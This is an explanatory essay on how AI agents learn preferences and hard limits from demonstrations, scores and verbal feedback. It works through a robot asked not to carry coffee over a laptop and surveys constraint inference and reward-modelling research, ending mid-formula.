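# Teaching AI agents limits and principles through verbal feedback

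## Examples, scores and words as ways of teaching an agent

An AI agent is a computer program, or a robot that runs one, that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The people who build and use agents can rarely write down in advance everything they want from them, so they teach the agents instead. A teacher can demonstrate the behaviour for the agent to copy, rate the agent's attempt with a single number (a scalar reward, or score), or comment on the attempt in ordinary language (verbal feedback). Language models made verbal feedback practical on a large scale because they can interpret sentences that no programmer prepared them for. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the term verbal feedback for any natural-language comment that an agent uses to improve its behaviour, whether it comes from a person, a tool, another model or the agent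 itself.

Suppose a household robot brings its owner a cup of coffee by the shortest route, which passes over an open laptop. Nothing spills, but the owner wants the robot to avoid the risk in future. The owner can guide the robot's arm along a better path, give the run a score of −1, or say "don't carry drinks over my laptop". This scenario is adapted from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which introduced FLEX, a system for correcting robots in words.

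The robot can learn from any of these responses that something was wrong with its run, or at least that the owner knows a better one. The responses differ a lot in what else it can learn from them, and a few terms help explain how.

### States, policies, rewards and features

A state is a description of the world at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the cup, the laptop and the owner. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving its arm ten centimetres to the left. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. When it follows that policy from the coffee machine to the owner, it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way, which is essentially the path of the cup. A reward is a number attached to a state or an action, and the robot looks for the policy that gives it the most total reward. The states, actions,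 rewards and rules by which actions change states make up a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward.

Features are the measurable properties from which the robot computes the reward: the distance from the cup to the laptop, the tilt of the cup, the time that has passed. In the simplest and most common form, the reward is a weighted sum of them:

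R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists the values of the features when the robot takes action a in state s, and w lists how much each feature counts, for or against. For a whole trajectory, the robot adds up the features along it and applies the same weights.

In an invented example, the robot tracks two features, the seconds the delivery takes and the seconds the cup spends above the laptop. The direct path takes 6 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop. The detour takes 9 seconds and avoids the laptop. If the owner's true weights are −1 for each second of delivery and −10 for each second above the laptop, the direct path scores −26 and the detour −9, so the detour is better. A robot that gives the laptop a weight of 0 computes −6 and −9, and takes the direct path. It plans correctly with either set of weights. If its designers had left the laptop off the list of features, the robot could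 have told the two paths apart only by delivery time.

In practice the robot does not know the owner's weights. It can infer them from demonstrations by looking for a reward under which the owner's behaviour would have been a good choice. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

A constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect however much reward breaking it would bring. The weight of −10 is only a penalty, so if the detour took 30 seconds, the robot would cross the laptop, scoring −26 instead of −30. In the formal version, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the robot maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost under a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the threshold is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. Most laptop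 owners presumably want a hard constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every run, while a soft one applies it only to the average, so a run that uses less energy can make up for one that uses more.

### Three forms of verbal feedback

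Comments come in different forms, and some carry little more information than a score. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) distinguish evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback. Evaluative feedback is praise or blame for what the learner did, such as "that was a bad route". Imperative feedback specifies what the learner should have done, as in "you should have gone round the laptop". Descriptive feedback identifies the things that matter, as in "I don't like drinks above my laptop".

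Their model makes the difference exact. The learner extracts two things from each comment: a sentiment, which is a number for how positive or negative it is, and a target, which is the set of features that the sentiment is about. It then looks for weights that would explain the sentiment. (The full model also allows for noise and for what the learner believed beforehand.)

If the owner says "that was a bad route", with a sentiment of −10, the target is the whole path just travelled, with 6 seconds of delivery and 2 seconds above the laptop. The robot learns only that 6w₁ + 2w₂ = −10, where w₁ is the weight on delivery time and w₂ is the weight on time above the laptop. Weights of −1 and −2 satisfy this equation, as do 0 and −5, or −5/3 and 0. The last pair would mean that the owner is merely impatient. "I don't like drinks above my laptop" targets only the laptop feature, so the robot can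 set that weight directly.

Imperative feedback, such as "you should have gone round", is about the path that the owner names. Here that path takes 9 seconds and never passes above the laptop. A robot that took the feedback only as approval of that path could conclude that the owner likes slow deliveries. To learn the intended lesson, it has to compare the named path with the one it took and work out why the owner would prefer the named one.

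"Don't carry drinks over my laptop" is phrased as a command, but it describes properties of a situation instead of one particular path, so in this scheme it is mostly descriptive feedback with a prohibition added.

This also applies outside robotics. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, give the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, give the answer 35, or say "you forgot to carry over the tens term". The mark would be the same for any mistake, and the right answer corrects just this sum. Only the comment describes an error that the pupil could look for in the next sum.

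### What a demonstration leaves open

If the owner guides the cup around the laptop once without saying anything, the robot has one good path to copy. That may be enough if the table never changes. Once the furniture moves, the robot needs information about what made the path good, and the demonstration leaves at least three things open: which feature the owner cared about, how far the rule extends, and whether the rule is a preference or a limit.

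The feature is uncertain because a path has many properties at once. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scene, in which the robot could interpret the same path as keeping close to the human, avoiding the laptop, doing both, or showing a taste for curved movements. The general problem is worse, because infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as Scobee and Sastry (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The most trivial one gives zero to everything, which makes every policy equally good.

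Demonstrations can also hide a feature that matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person so busy keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions that the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. They model the probability that the person produces a path τ as proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where wᵢ is the true weight of feature i and βᵢ measures how consistently the person attends to it while demonstrating. The two quantities enter only as a product. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the owner may not care about the laptop, or may care a great deal and have been watching the cup. More demonstrations of the same kind will not separate the two cases.

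Scope is the range of cases that a rule covers. Even if a robot has correctly identified the laptop as the object to avoid, one path around it doesn't show whether the owner meant this laptop, all laptops, all electronics, or anything that a spill would ruin, including the papers on the desk. It also doesn't show whether the rule applies to carrying only coffee, any liquid, or anything heavy enough to crack a screen. A robot that interprets the rule too narrowly will carry soup over a phone, and one that interprets it too broadly may refuse to cross the desk at all.

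The owner's choice of path doesn't show whether avoiding the laptop is a preference or a limit. In the example above, an owner who chooses a 9-second detour over a 6-second direct path accepts 3 extra seconds to avoid 2 seconds above the laptop. If each second of delivery counts −1, the laptop's weight must be below −1.5 per second. Weights of −2, −10 and −1,000 all fit, as does an outright ban. To narrow this down, the robot would have to watch the owner face a much longer detour, and even then a large enough penalty could explain any finite detour the owner accepted. Gaurav and colleagues concede that it is hard to say whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. They therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward and has only to find the constraint. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption is usual in the field.

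The agent can't learn any of this, or what the better path was, from a single score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret a −1 as the person choosing the path they expected over the one the robot took. The robot can then conclude only that the expected path was better, without seeing what that path was. The owner might have objected to the laptop, the speed, the tilt of the cup or the choice of mug. Agents that work in text face a similar problem. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on language models that solve problems step by step, describes scoring as a many-to-one mapping, in which quite different logical errors can get the same score.

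With scores from enough runs over different routes, the robot could learn that passing over the laptop leads to low scores. If the routes also passed over other objects, it could learn something about which objects the limit covers. This takes many runs, and in some of them the robot will carry coffee over a laptop.

The sentence is better at identifying the feature, because it names it outright. It only partly clarifies the scope. "Drinks" covers more than coffee, but "my laptop" may or may not be shorthand for electronics in general. "Don't" suggests a limit, although people also say it about mild dislikes. Other sentences are vaguer. If the owner says only "Stay away", as in an example from Hwang and colleagues, the robot needs the demonstration to work out what to stay away from.

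### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter and what should fill them. Four positions cover most of the ground.

1. Demonstrations are enough, because a learner that sees an expert pass up a higher reward can infer, as Scobee and Sastry do, that something forbids the more rewarding behaviour.
2. A score is enough, because every goal comes down to maximising the expected sum of one number, a claim that Richard Sutton put forward as the "reward hypothesis" and whose exact conditions Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out.
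3. The teacher should state limits and relevant features in words and, as the FLEX paper proposes for features, leave demonstrations to settle how much each one weighs.
4. The teacher should also give the reasons, because a learner that knows why a rule exists can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw, as Anthropic argued in January 2026 when it published a new constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude.

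These views are less exclusive than a list suggests. Someone who thinks that all goals reduce to one number can still treat sentences as evidence about that number, as Jeon and colleagues do with demonstrations, scores and language. Opponents of the second view doubt that one number can represent everything a teacher means. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the example of a lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for any loss of a greater one. An owner who would accept any delay to keep coffee away from the laptop has roughly this kind of ordering.

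Some who favour giving reasons also use rules. Anthropic keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, arguing that bright lines make a model's actions easier to predict and test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two appears to work best. In the robot example, the person could add "because a spill would ruin it" to the rule. The robot could then work out that an empty cup is harmless and that a phone deserves the same care as a laptop, neither of which follows from the rule alone.

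Three questions divide the four views, and evidence can bear on each of them.

One question is how much a learner can get out of a sentence. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a bare reward with a comment that a summary is mostly accurate but overlooks the main character's motivation. A writer who gets the comment knows what to fix and where. Scores are simple to collect and optimise, so the case for them holds if such comments save only a few rounds of trial and error, but it is much weaker if they save thousands.

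Whether telling an agent works better than showing it may depend on what is being taught. Telling a robot not to carry coffee over a laptop takes a second, but describing how its seven-jointed arm should move around the laptop would take much longer. Hwang and colleagues propose using demonstrations to show how to act and language to specify what is important. That is plausible for a simple rule like the one about the laptop, but less obvious for subtler limits, which a teacher may follow without being able to put them into words.

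The remaining question is whether the lesson lasts after the teacher stops speaking. Tayal and colleagues sort verbal feedback by when it takes effect. The owner's sentence can be part of the task description before the robot starts, redirect a run already under way, or serve as training material that changes the robot's policy. A correction during a run does not change the underlying model, although a written memory can carry the correction over to later runs. Training does change the model, but often someone first reduces the sentence to a preference between two behaviours or a single number, which may discard the detail that made the sentence useful. A robot has internalised the lesson when it keeps drinks away from the laptop without the sentence in its input.

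## The case that demonstrations are enough

When the owner guides the cup round the laptop, the route is longer than it had to be. If the robot already knows that the owner likes quick deliveries, it can infer that the owner probably had a reason for the detour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives this argument its strongest form. If a demonstration is the best safe route by the expert's standards, such as speed, then every route to the same goal that does better by those standards must break some limit, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

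One detour therefore gives the robot many examples of unsafe routes that nobody has to demonstrate. Chou and colleagues randomly generate more efficient routes, using what they know of the robot's physics, and divide the space into cells. They then look for a way to label the cells so that every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every more efficient route passes through at least one unsafe cell. A single route of the second kind doesn't show which of its cells are unsafe, but overlaps between routes help narrow them down.

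There is also a good practical argument against relying on words. People who ask a friend to make toast don't add that the friend shouldn't break the plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that users easily forget to specify such limits for a robot, because a human helper would understand them without being told. Users still obey these limits when they do the task themselves, so a demonstration can record a rule that nobody thought to mention.

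### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The argument only works if the robot knows what the owner wants apart from the limit. Inverse reinforcement learning is the obvious way to learn this, and its most widely used version is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008.

It starts from the totals of the features. Suppose the robot's deliveries take as long on average as the owner's and spend as much time above the laptop. If the reward is a weighted sum of those two features, the robot then earns exactly what the owner earns, whatever the weights are. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, matching the totals is therefore a reasonable definition of imitating someone. Many patterns of behaviour can have the same totals, though. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which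 means the most random one that still matches. It gives each route τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward of the route and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The model describes someone who usually takes the best route and sometimes a worse one.

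The robot adjusts the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each adjustment as the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the current weights predict. If the owner spends less time above the laptop than predicted, the robot lowers the weight on that feature. The fitting ends when the two sets of totals agree.

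Take the two paths from the earlier example, a direct one of 6 seconds with 2 of them above the laptop, and a detour of 9 seconds that avoids it. Say the owner takes the detour nine times out of ten. The detour must then be nine times as likely as the direct path, so its reward must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2:

9w₁ − (6w₁ + 2w₂) = 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 2.2

Weights of −1 for each second of delivery and −2.6 for each second above the laptop satisfy this. So do 0 and −1.1, which describe an owner who doesn't care about speed, and 0.73 and 0, which describe one who enjoys slow deliveries and doesn't mind about the laptop. All three pairs predict the same behaviour at this table but different behaviour if the furniture is rearranged. Maximum entropy determines which behaviour to predict, but it can leave the weights undetermined. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the whole problem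 "inherently ill-posed" for this sort of reason.

### Inferring a prohibition from a known reward

Scobee and Sastry turn the problem round. They take the reward as known and look for the constraint. The reward can be a generic one, such as reaching the goal quickly, or one that the robot learned from the same people before the limit existed. Their method then goes through these steps:

1. Compute how probable each route would be if the person cared only about the known reward, using the formula above.
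2. List the candidate constraints, each of which bans a single state, a single action or a single feature.
3. Discard every candidate that would rule out a route that someone demonstrated.
4. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of all the routes it would remove, and adopt the one with the largest sum.
5. Recompute the probabilities with this ban in place and repeat, until the next ban would improve the fit too little to be worth adding.

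The fourth step follows from the formula. Under a constraint C, a permitted route τ has probability exp(R(τ)) / Z(C), where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the routes that C allows. The reward is known, so the numerator is fixed, and a ban can make the demonstrations more probable only by reducing Z(C). Z(C) falls most when the ban removes the routes the person would otherwise have been most likely to take, so a ban on those routes best explains a detour.

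The second step needs the short list because, if the robot could ban any combination of states and actions, the best-fitting explanation would always be that everything the owner didn't do is forbidden. Even with the list, finding the best combination of bans is computationally hard, so the method adds them one at a time.

Scobee and Sastry tried this on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor between them. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the ordinary reward, essentially a preference for short walks, from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred that something was in the middle. It banned only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but its bans made all of the covered squares unlikely places to walk. It also banned three squares where there was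 nothing.

This is real human behaviour, and the method got the main thing right without anyone describing the obstacle. But the case was favourable, because the researchers had recordings from before the limit existed and the obstacle lay directly in the way. The method also only had to work out which squares of floor to avoid, not whether the volunteers were avoiding this obstacle or obstacles in general.

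### The coffee example in numbers

Suppose the robot can deliver the coffee by three routes with known rewards: 3 for going over the laptop, 2 for going around it, and 0 for a harmless but slow route through the hall. The owner demonstrates the route around the laptop. The exponentials of the rewards are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so with no constraint the owner's choice has a probability of 7.4/28.5, or 0.26, under the model. Banning the route over the laptop raises this to 7.4/8.4, or 0.88.

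The table shows these probabilities and what they would be if the laptop were out of the way, making the route over it worth −3 instead of 3.

| Routes banned | Probability of going around, laptop route worth 3 | Probability of going around, laptop route worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.876 |
| Over the laptop | 0.88 | 0.881 |
| The long way | 0.27 | 0.993 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the first scene, the method correctly bans the laptop route first. But banning the long way as well raises the probability to 1, so the fit improves even though the owner has no such rule. The method therefore needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the demonstrated behaviour. When every demonstration is the same, it equals −ln of the probability in the table. It starts at 1.35, falls to 0.13 with the laptop ban,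 and falls to 0 with both bans. The method stops when the next ban would lower the divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The second ban lowers it by 0.127, so the robot would ban the harmless long way too.

More demonstrations can help if the owner's routes vary as much as the model assumes. With the laptop route banned, such an owner would take the long way in about 12% of deliveries, so 20 demonstrations would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such trip. One is enough to rule out a ban on the long way. Scobee and Sastry also found that more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints in their simulations on a nine-by-nine grid. But a single careless trip over the laptop rules out the laptop ban too, because the method can learn only constraints that every demonstration respects.

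In the second scene, the laptop ban barely improves the fit, raising the probability from 0.876 to 0.881, because the owner would hardly ever have gone that way. The method first bans the long way, which is harmless, because doing so lowers the divergence by 0.126. It then stops without adding the laptop ban, which would lower the divergence by only 0.007, so the dangerous route stays allowed. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would remove the ban on the long way but still not add the laptop ban. In the grid simulation, the method missed one of the real constraints for the same reason. That constraint banned a diagonal move that led away from the goal and that hardly any agent would have chosen.

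If the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a laptop ban, one trip around the laptop in the first scene raises that to 77%, while the demonstration in the second scene leaves it at 50%. The limit applies in both scenes, and the robot will need it in the second as soon as someone moves the coffee machine so that the shorter route passes over the laptop.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal both the reward and the limits

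All of this assumes the robot knows the reward. If it doesn't, it has to choose between two explanations of the first scene. Either the laptop route is worth 3 to the owner but a rule forbids it, or the route is worth −3 and there is no rule. In the table, the owner is predicted to go around in 88.1% of deliveries under the first explanation and 87.6% under the second. The clearest sign of the second would be a delivery over the laptop, which under the model happens about once every 170 deliveries.

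More data would eventually separate those two, but other pairs produce identical behaviour however much data is collected. Even with no limits, behaviour determines a reward only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. Roughly, one can add a bonus for entering any part of the room and subtract the same amount for leaving it. This changes the total reward of every route between the same two points equally, so the best route stays the best.

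*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an active limit, meaning one the behaviour has reached, adds further ambiguity. In its example, which has one state and two actions, a rule allows the second action at most three quarters of the time, and the expert uses it exactly that often. The expert may want no more than that, or might use it constantly if the rule allowed. Raising the reward for the second action doesn't change the behaviour, so no record of the behaviour can reveal how strongly the expert wants to use it.

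The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns 10 and the second shortest earns 9, but the expert always takes the second. A ban on the shortest path would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5 for taking it. If the second path later earns only 8, a robot that learned the penalty will take the shortest path, which is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, even though the expert always avoided it.

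This is why methods usually assume that the learner already knows the reward. They then generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Assuming a known reward is reasonable when the reward is just delivery time, but it is a strong assumption when the owner also cares about noise, the carpet and not startling the cat.

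### Laptop or electronics

Knowing the reward doesn't help the robot learn a rule's scope. Suppose one rule bans drinks above laptops and another bans drinks above all electronics. In a room where the only device is a laptop, the two rules remove the same routes. Z(C) is therefore the same for both, and so is the probability of anything the owner might demonstrate. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand demonstrations in that room would leave the robot's relative confidence in the two rules unchanged. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that when two constraints differ only in places where the expert never goes, there is no clear way to choose between them.

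Preferring the smaller constraint doesn't settle it on the evidence either, because the two rules are equally restrictive in that room. A robot that prefers rules about narrower categories will choose "laptop", but that preference comes from its designers and isn't evidence of what the owner wants. A robot that already knows what coffee does to a phone might well guess "electronics" and be right, but it didn't learn that from the demonstration.

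The phone has to be not only on the table but also on a route that the owner would otherwise want to take. If it lies out of the way, the owner's failure to carry coffee over it is about as informative as the laptop was in the second scene. It is much easier to rule out a strict ban covering all electronics, since the owner only has to carry coffee over the phone once.

### Demonstrations from many tasks

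The natural reply is that the agent can watch the owner do more tasks. The owner may avoid a route when fetching coffee but use it when watering plants, so the agent can learn that the route is allowed, while the laptop stays off limits in both tasks. Variety can also help the agent learn rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two experts who pursue the same reward in suitably different environments can reveal it up to an added constant.

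Kim and colleagues infer limits from demonstrations through a contest between two programs. One looks for behaviour that earns the known reward within the current constraint, and the other adjusts the constraint to penalise whatever the first program does that the expert doesn't. When there are several tasks, a single constraint has to fit all of them. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through walls but was penalised for doing so. The learner was given expert runs for ten tasks, each with its own start and goal, but not the real maze. When it learned from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

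That answers the worry that the robot will forbid everything it hasn't seen, but it comes with conditions. For exact recovery, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the limit must reduce each expert's reward. A table divided into 100 cells with 4 possible moves would require 400 experts. They call exact recovery too strong a goal and instead prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, enough tasks ensure that the robot is nearly as safe as the expert on average. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But a robot can be safe on average and still fail every time a rare situation occurs. If a phone lies on the short route in one delivery out of 200, a robot that crosses it every time is still safe in 99.5% of deliveries.

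In the researchers' simpler tests, on limits to speed and position, the method recovered the true limit from a single task. But they had restricted the learned constraint to a function of the relevant variable. In effect, they had told the learner which feature mattered, which is much of what the owner's sentence about the laptop does.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the assumption that the reward is known, which they consider often unrealistic. When limits apply to expected cost, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. The robot therefore records the average feature values of each demonstrated policy and uses only behaviour whose averages are a mixture of those. It can then pursue new goals within this safe set. In their driving example, it learns from demonstrations of left and right turns and then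 drives straight on. They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which would treat the limits as part of the reward, cannot guarantee safety in this setting.

This partly solves the phone problem. If time above a phone is one of the robot's features and is zero in every demonstration, the robot will keep drinks away from phones. But it will also keep them away from newspapers, place mats and anything else on its list of features that no demonstration crossed. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, so the guarantee requires this caution. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only recombine what it has seen and may do very badly on a new task.

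### Learning limits without unsafe data

Some methods need examples of bad behaviour as well as good, or need the robot to explore and make mistakes. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs neither. The robot first learns from the demonstrations how its actions change the world. It then takes short stretches of demonstrated behaviour, changes the actions at random, and simulates the next 24 steps. If a simulated stretch earns more reward than the expert's, counting an estimate of future reward, the robot treats it as an example of breaking the limit.

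The justification is a small theorem that formalizes the earlier argument about higher-reward routes. If the expert's behaviour was the best possible within the limits, and the simulation and the estimate of later reward are exact, any alternative with a higher reward must break a limit somewhere. A second part of the method looks for points in the demonstrations where the expert could have gained reward by a slight change and didn't, because a limit was probably in the way.

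In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the region the robot marked as unsafe with the true unsafe region, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.707, while ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe runs, averaged 0.425. On five simulated walking and running tasks, their method produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The theorem's assumptions never hold exactly, but when the researchers checked the higher-reward alternatives against the true limits, at least 92% of them in each task contained a violation.

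The largest of those reductions took a four-legged robot with a speed limit from 87.5 violations per 1,000 steps to 2.8. The smallest took a two-legged runner with a limit on its position from 83 to 54, which is still a lot for a hard limit. The method also depends heavily on the known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that a neural network had learned, violations in another four-legged task rose from 15.3 to 89.4, slightly worse than ICSDICE. Training the network to match how the true reward changes from place to place brought the figure down to 67, but that requires having the true reward.

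The method can't find limits this way if breaking them would earn the expert no extra reward. It keeps only alternatives that earn a higher reward than the demonstration, and a laptop route worth −3 doesn't.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

So far the expert has just been doing the task. An expert who knows that someone is watching can give a better demonstration. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who wants to teach may wash their hands with exaggerated care after touching the raw meat, so that the observer notices that washing matters.

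They model this as reasoning about the observer. An observer who sees a route j works out how probable each reward function R is, assuming that the person is just doing the task. The teacher then chooses a route according to how strongly it would lead the observer to the right answer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

A teacher with a higher α chooses the most informative route more reliably. Similarly, 2, 18 and 202 are more informative examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are correct.

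In the first of two experiments, 60 people recruited online moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned one based on the later performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal. Those showing a partner the goal took the path that best distinguished it from the others in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

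The second experiment is closer to the laptop problem. Another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or worth −2 points, which gives eight possible sets of rules. After everyone had learned the rules by trial and error, some just played, and others played knowing that another person would watch and apply what they learned to a different grid. Those who just played took the efficient route, while the demonstrators wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have done, and went back and forth at the boundaries. The demonstrators returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who just played, and earned about as many points.

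Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm assumes that people are just doing the task, not teaching it, but it still recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. This is strong support for the view that demonstrations can carry much more information than they usually do. However, the setting made the rewards easier to recover. The colours were the only features that could matter, they were clearly visible, and the algorithm was set up in advance so that no tile except the goal could be worth more than zero.

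Our owner could use the same trick by putting the laptop on the shortest route before demonstrating, which turns the uninformative second scene into the first. Carrying the cup over a newspaper would show that paper is fine. To teach "electronics", the owner could lay out a phone and a tablet and deliberately carry the cup around each. But the owner must already have thought of the phone, and could then just mention it. This approach also gives up the advantage that Kim and colleagues started from, that people demonstrate limits they would never think to mention.

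## The case that a score is enough

An owner who has thought of the phone can mention it, and someone who thinks a score is enough has no objection. On this view, the remark matters because it shows how much the owner minds coffee being carried above a phone, which can be expressed as a number. Detours and scowls are evidence about the same reward function. Once the robot has a good estimate of that function, it can plan its own routes, even in rooms where the owner has never said anything.

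The view therefore doesn't require the robot to learn from scores alone. But it is hard to defend if turning a comment into a number loses useful information or teaches the robot something the owner didn't mean.

### One reward behind every signal

Jeon and colleagues develop this idea as reward-rational choice. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options and assume that the person tends to choose the option that leads to the most reward. For each kind of human behaviour, the robot's designers must specify the options. They also need a grounding, a rule that converts each option into the robot behaviour it would bring about, because a reward function applies to routes and can't be applied directly to a sentence.

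The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function, ψ(c) is the route that c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If an option could lead to several routes, the robot uses their average reward. When the options are the routes themselves and β is 1, this is the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations.

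The formula covers some unlikely sources of evidence. When a person switches a robot off instead of letting it continue, the robot can infer that stopping immediately was better than carrying out the rest of its plan. If the shortest way across a room is over a spotless carpet, people have presumably been walking around it. Even a handwritten reward function counts only as evidence, since the engineer chose it for how well it worked in the places where they tried it.

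The coffee routes can also show how the formula handles a sentence. The route around the laptop is worth 2 and the one through the hall is worth 0. The robot thinks the route over the laptop is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3 to the owner. It is about to take that route when the owner says "not over the laptop". Silence would have led to the crossing, while the sentence leads to one of the other two routes, which are worth 1 on average. With β at 1, the probability that the owner would speak up is 0.12 if the crossing is worth 3 and 0.98 if it is worth −3. The robot should now be 89% confident that the crossing is worth −3. If the owner then also demonstrates the route around the laptop, the robot multiplies in the probability of that choice under each hypothesis, and its confidence rises to 97%.

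So one calculation handles both the sentence and the demonstration. It can also help the robot decide which kind of feedback to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two routes became more useful later for fine-tuning.

An agent also avoids some foolish interpretations by considering what else the person could have said. For example, a robot could obey "do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

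But the answer depends on which options the designers assume. If they assume that silence would have left the robot to pick one of the three routes at random, the same sentence would make it only 70% confident. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may get the options wrong when nobody has listed them, and that some feedback won't fit their scheme.

The grounding can also discard part of what the owner said. In a room where the only device is a laptop, a robot that grounds sentences in routes can't tell "not over the laptop" from "not over electronics". The owner's choice of word settles the scope, but the robot is left with the same ambiguity as after a demonstration. A defender of scores can fix this by having the robot connect the words to features instead of routes, as one of the methods below does.

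### Training by approval

Programs learned from human scores long before they could understand much language. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict how much the person will approve of each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't count the approval it expects for later actions, because the person has presumably already considered an action's consequences when judging it.

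James MacGlashan and colleagues questioned what the feedback signal measures when they introduced COACH in 2017. People often praise a beginner for something they would take for granted from an expert, so an action that earns approval in the first lesson can stop earning it by the tenth. COACH therefore treats the signal as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly.

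Both methods need someone to watch the agent throughout training. Reward modelling reduces the need for this supervision. In the version Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives the preferred clip the higher total reward. The formula above models each choice, with the two clips as the options. The agent then trains on the network's scores, most of them for behaviour that no person sees. Developers of language models later used this approach to turn models that only continue text into assistants.

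In all of these methods, the person gives no reason for their choice. An owner might prefer the clip of the detour because of the laptop or because a cup stayed level, and the network has to learn which from many other pairs of clips.

### From a comment to a set of weights

The method of Sumers and colleagues lets the owner give the reason and still produces a reward function. As in the first laptop example, their learner reduces each comment to a sentiment, ζ, and a target, f. For praise or blame, f counts the features of the whole run, and for a description it marks the features the teacher named.

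It then assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

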